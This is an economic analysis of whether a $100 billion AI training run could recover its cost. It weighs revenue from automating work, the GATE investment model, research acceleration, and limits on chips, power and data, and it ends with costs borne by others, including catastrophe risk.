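The largest developers are close to the yearly figure. Epoch AI found that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If those rates continue, OpenAI will spend about $150 billion in 2027 and Anthropic will pass an annual rate of $100 billion that spring, though Anthropic's commitments so far imply a slower rise. 정 (2026) reports in *천문학적 AI 투자⋯美 빅테크, 어디에 얼마나 쓰나* that OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure by 2030. If $50 billion of that falls in 2026, spending from 2027 through 2030 will average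 about $200 billion a year.

A final run costing $100 billion, about 200 times as much as Grok 4's, is much further off. If the record cost was still around $500 million in July 2026, it would reach $100 billion in late 2030 at the recent growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, or in mid-2032 at the older rate of 2.4-fold.

### One percent of the world's wages

It would be hard to pay for such a run by selling better versions of today's products. The run would need $111 billion of extra revenue each year, which equals 44% of Google's search revenue or nearly half of American developers' total pay. The usual argument for the run is therefore that AI will do a noticeable share of all paid work.

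Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, the low end of the range Shulman gave Patel. A developer whose model captured 1% of that would take in $500 billion a year. If the run had a 20% chance of producing such a model, one year's expected revenue would be $100 billion, the cost of the run.

Some of that revenue has to pay for inference, but the model may earn revenue for more than a year. With a 60% gross margin and 18 months of use, success would bring in $450 billion of gross profit, so the run needs a 22% chance of success to break even on average. The table varies the share captured and the delay before customers start paying. It assumes that a failed run earns nothing and that investors require a 10% annual return.

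| Share of world wages captured | Revenue per year | Chance needed, no delay | Two-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $125 billion | 89% | over 100% | over 100% |
| 0.5% | $250 billion | 44% | 54% | 72% |
| 1% | $500 billion | 22% | 27% | 36% |
| 2% | $1 trillion | 11% | 13% | 18% |
| 5% | $2.5 trillion | 4% | 5% | 7% |

A 1% share of world wages is conceivable, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in August 2026 already equaled about 0.2%. But in the table, a single model has to earn the full 1%, on top of what the firm would have earned without it.

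The delay columns also make the run look better than it is, because a model that lasts 18 months can't earn revenue that arrives in five years. A later model will earn it, and will cost far less to train. If the cost of a given result keeps falling about fourfold a year, a $100 billion result will cost roughly $90 million in five years. The prospect of automating labour therefore justifies paying for the run now only if the model starts doing that work soon after training ends.

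Competition makes it hard for a developer to keep earning even 1% of the world's wages. Suppose a model does a tenth of the world's work and charges a tenth of the wage, which brings in 1% of all wages, or $500 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. If the model's price fell as quickly, it would have to do 130% of the world's work a year later to earn the same revenue. Prices on OpenRouter have fallen more slowly, by 71% a year, but even that would cut revenue to $145 billion after a year unless usage grew.

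On the other hand, developers needn't charge much for an agent's work if enough agents are running. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, using leading models. Working around the clock, 33 million agents would bring in $500 billion a year at $1.73 an hour each, and 171 million would bring in the same amount at 33 cents. Few employers would find those prices too high if the agents could do the work. The estimate covers the whole industry, though, so no single developer could run all of those agents.

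### How much would a planner for the whole world spend?

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this bet for the world economy. In the model, an imaginary planner divides each year's world output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time.

Money spent on AI first buys effective compute, which is the number of operations adjusted for how efficiently the methods use them. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), gives the price as

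cost of one effective FLOP per year = 1 / (H × S)

H is how many FLOP per year a dollar of hardware can perform, and S is how many effective FLOP each of those FLOP is worth. An H100 costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so H is about 10^18. Spending on research raises both H and S, but each improvement can make the next one harder to find. Better methods get more effective FLOP from every chip already installed, while better chips help only future purchases. Buying a lot of hardware at once also raises its price.

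The planner then splits the compute between training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and inference, which runs more "digital workers" on those tasks. Extra inference can partly replace training:

effective training compute = C × ι^(1/m)

C is the compute of the largest run, ι (iota) is how many times more inference the model uses on a task, and m is between 1 and 2. If m is 2, using a hundred times more inference has the same effect as making the training run ten times larger. A firm could therefore skip the larger run and pay a hundred times more for each difficult answer, which makes sense if customers ask few difficult questions. According to the paper, this trade works only over a few orders of magnitude, so inference can't replace larger runs indefinitely.

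Finally, AI and human labour combine with capital to produce output. The tasks complement each other, so the ones AI can't do hold back the rest. A parameter ρ (rho), set at −0.65, controls how strongly. In the standard formula for such a combination, if AI does a share f of tasks without limit and people move to the others, the supply of labour is multiplied by

(1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ) = (1 − f)^(−2.54)

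If people can't move, the exponent is 1/ρ, or −1.54.

| Share of tasks AI does | Labour supply if people move | Labour supply if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

Output grows less than this because factories and land don't multiply as fast. But the table helps explain why GATE produces rapid growth well before AI can do everything. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks.

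The planner spends heavily long before AI earns much because the potential gains are so large. In the model, the best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho then made the planner undervalue the benefits of research, which barely changed the figure. Also adding a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks reduced investment to about 15% of output. Actual spending on AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

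Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They can't fully explain it, though, and accept that the GATE model may be wrong in ways investors can see. That possibility deserves more weight than they give it. GATE assumes that AI can eventually do any task given enough compute, and that software can replace a manual worker without a robot. In its default version, world output also grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

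A planner also counts every benefit to society, while a firm counts only its own revenue. A firm would lose money on a $100 billion run if customers paid only $50 billion for the result, even if the run made the world $5 trillion richer. GATE gives a reason to think that spending far more on AI could be worthwhile for the world, but it doesn't show that any one company could recover the cost of such a run.

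### What if the model speeds up AI research?

A model that helps improve AI could repay part of its cost even if it brought in no revenue. Shulman's argument to Patel starts from the history of computer chips, where the number of people working on them rose 18-fold while computing per dollar improved a million-fold. That is about four doublings of researchers for 20 doublings of performance. If AI did the research, each doubling of performance would also double the number of AI researchers a firm could run for the same money, which is far more than the next doubling requires.

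He expects software to matter most at first, because a better method works immediately on chips a firm already owns. In 2023 he estimated that the efficiency of methods doubles about every eight months, and guessed that each doubling takes 25% to 35% more effort than the last. The table assumes 30% and varies how much each doubling adds to the effective research workforce.

| Gain in research workforce per doubling | First doubling | Fourth doubling | Time for all four |
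|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 17.6 months | 50 months |
| 30% | 8 months | 8 months | 32 months |
| 100% | 8 months | 2.2 months | 19 months |

Progress speeds up if the gain is above 30%, until the methods approach the best that the hardware allows, but slows down if the gain is below 30%, even though AI is helping. Experiments on large models use scarce chips, so a firm with twice as many AI researchers may get much less than twice as much research. Patel also suspected that a few exceptional people make most of the breakthroughs. Shulman accepted that such bottlenecks would delay most of the returns until AI can do nearly the whole job.

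The savings could still be very large. Suppose that better methods normally cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, and that a new model doubles the pace, so that the cut is ninefold. After a year, a run that would have cost $100 billion at the normal pace would cost $33 billion. The $67 billion saved would repay two thirds of the $100 billion spent on training the new model.

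To claim all of that saving, the firm must keep the new methods from its rivals. And if a $10 billion model could have sped up research just as much, the extra $90 billion was wasted. Even so, this is probably the strongest argument for paying early, because a firm can put the model to work on its own research without waiting for customers to reorganise their businesses.

### Slow customers and distant forecasts

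Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Much of the $50 trillion pays for open-ended work, such as managing people or deciding what a customer needs, so success in coding may not spread to other jobs as quickly as a developer hopes.

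Amodei shares some of this caution about customers. He told Patel that a finished Covid vaccine took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that polio survives 50 years after its vaccine. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, and finds it hard to imagine that revenue won't reach trillions of dollars before 2030. But in his slow case, revenue is in the low hundreds of billions in 2028 and takes another two years to reach the trillions. A developer that paid for a $100 billion run in 2027 to serve that market would probably have replaced the model before most of the revenue arrived.

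Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median answers of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

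To justify the run, developers need only 1% of wages, which AI could earn while remaining worse than good professionals at many jobs. The panel's dates would rule out a run that needed AI to do everything, but they are weaker evidence against a $100 billion run than against GATE's most extreme results. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, already a long time ago in this field.

### Spending reaches $100 billion and progress stalls

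Shulman's own pessimistic case is that the technology falls short, rather than that too few customers want it. He thought the money, factories and scientists moving into AI would probably be enough to produce very advanced systems. If they weren't, spending could then grow only about as fast as the economy.

A stall would make the next tenfold increase very slow. If spending grew only at the rate of economic growth Patel suggested, about 2% a year, it would take 116 years to rise tenfold. Chips would still improve, and if they did so at the recent 49% a year, that and the spending growth together could give a firm ten times the compute in five and a half years. At the fivefold yearly growth in compute since 2020, the same increase takes 17 months.

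The world is getting closer to the limits Shulman had in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry. Fourfold growth would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030.

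If progress stalled and nobody could train a much better model, the last one might stay in use for five years instead of 18 months. At a 60% margin, the firm would then need $33 billion in revenue a year to repay $100 billion, compared with $111 billion a year over 18 months. However, a stall would also give rivals time to catch up and cut prices, so the firm might not keep a 60% margin for long.

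### Are there enough chips, power and data?

At $2 per chip-hour, $100 billion buys 50 billion H100-hours. A 104-day run on that budget would use 20 million H100s, about as many as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. Capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the run would need 15% of the world's AI chip capacity at the end of 2027 and 6% at the end of 2028, which is still a very large share for one company to devote to one model.

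Epoch AI found that the shortages in 2025 were in the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside each processor and the advanced packaging that joins them, rather than in the processors themselves. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. High revenue from AI could pay for faster factory building, but only if the revenue comes before the run.

A $100 billion run would perform about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 3,600 times GPT-4's compute, if each H100 did 400 trillion useful operations a second. Newer chips would increase that total. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, on a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. A $100 billion run is within that compute limit.

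Power is the tightest constraint in the 2024 estimate. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a $1 trillion campus would draw about 26 gigawatts and could finish the run in 104 days. Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied American developer could gather about 8 gigawatts for one run in 2030 by linking data centres in different regions, with a range from 2 to 45. Stretching the run to nine months would reduce the power needed to about 10 gigawatts and the cost of the cluster to about $385 billion.

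The 8-gigawatt estimate may already be too low. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and forecast more than 10 in 2027, though all its customers and experiments share that capacity.

Whether there will be enough data is harder to judge. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the run would train a model with about 24 trillion parameters on 490 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expected between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens to be available by 2030, counting images and video. At the low end, the firm would have to use model-written text or put more of the money into reinforcement learning. The time signals take to travel between chips would limit only runs more than 40 times this size.

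None of these limits rules out a $100 billion run by about 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also finds that current growth could continue until then, and lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips and energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown.

### Costs the firm doesn't pay

Shulman told Patel that his estimate of the payoff holds only "if you're going to get the good version" of the technology and not a catastrophe, a condition that a firm's break-even calculation does not include.

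A developer counts only its own revenue from a run, which leaves out most of the effect on other people, good and bad. If employers pay the developer $500 billion for AI to do work that used to cost $5 trillion in wages, they save $4.5 trillion, but the people who did that work lose up to $5 trillion unless they find other jobs. GATE can't show whether this is fair, because it models everyone as one typical household, which gains as a customer whatever it loses as a worker.

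Disasters matter even more to the calculation. Suppose the run has a one in a thousand chance of causing harm equal to one year of world output, about $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, as much as the run costs. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected harm is $1 trillion. The firm's owners can lose no more than the value of their shares, so most of this harm would fall on others, and a run that is bad for the world can still be a good investment for the owners. Potlogea and Ho leave such harms out of their $25 trillion estimate too, and say readers should weigh them against the case for investing more.
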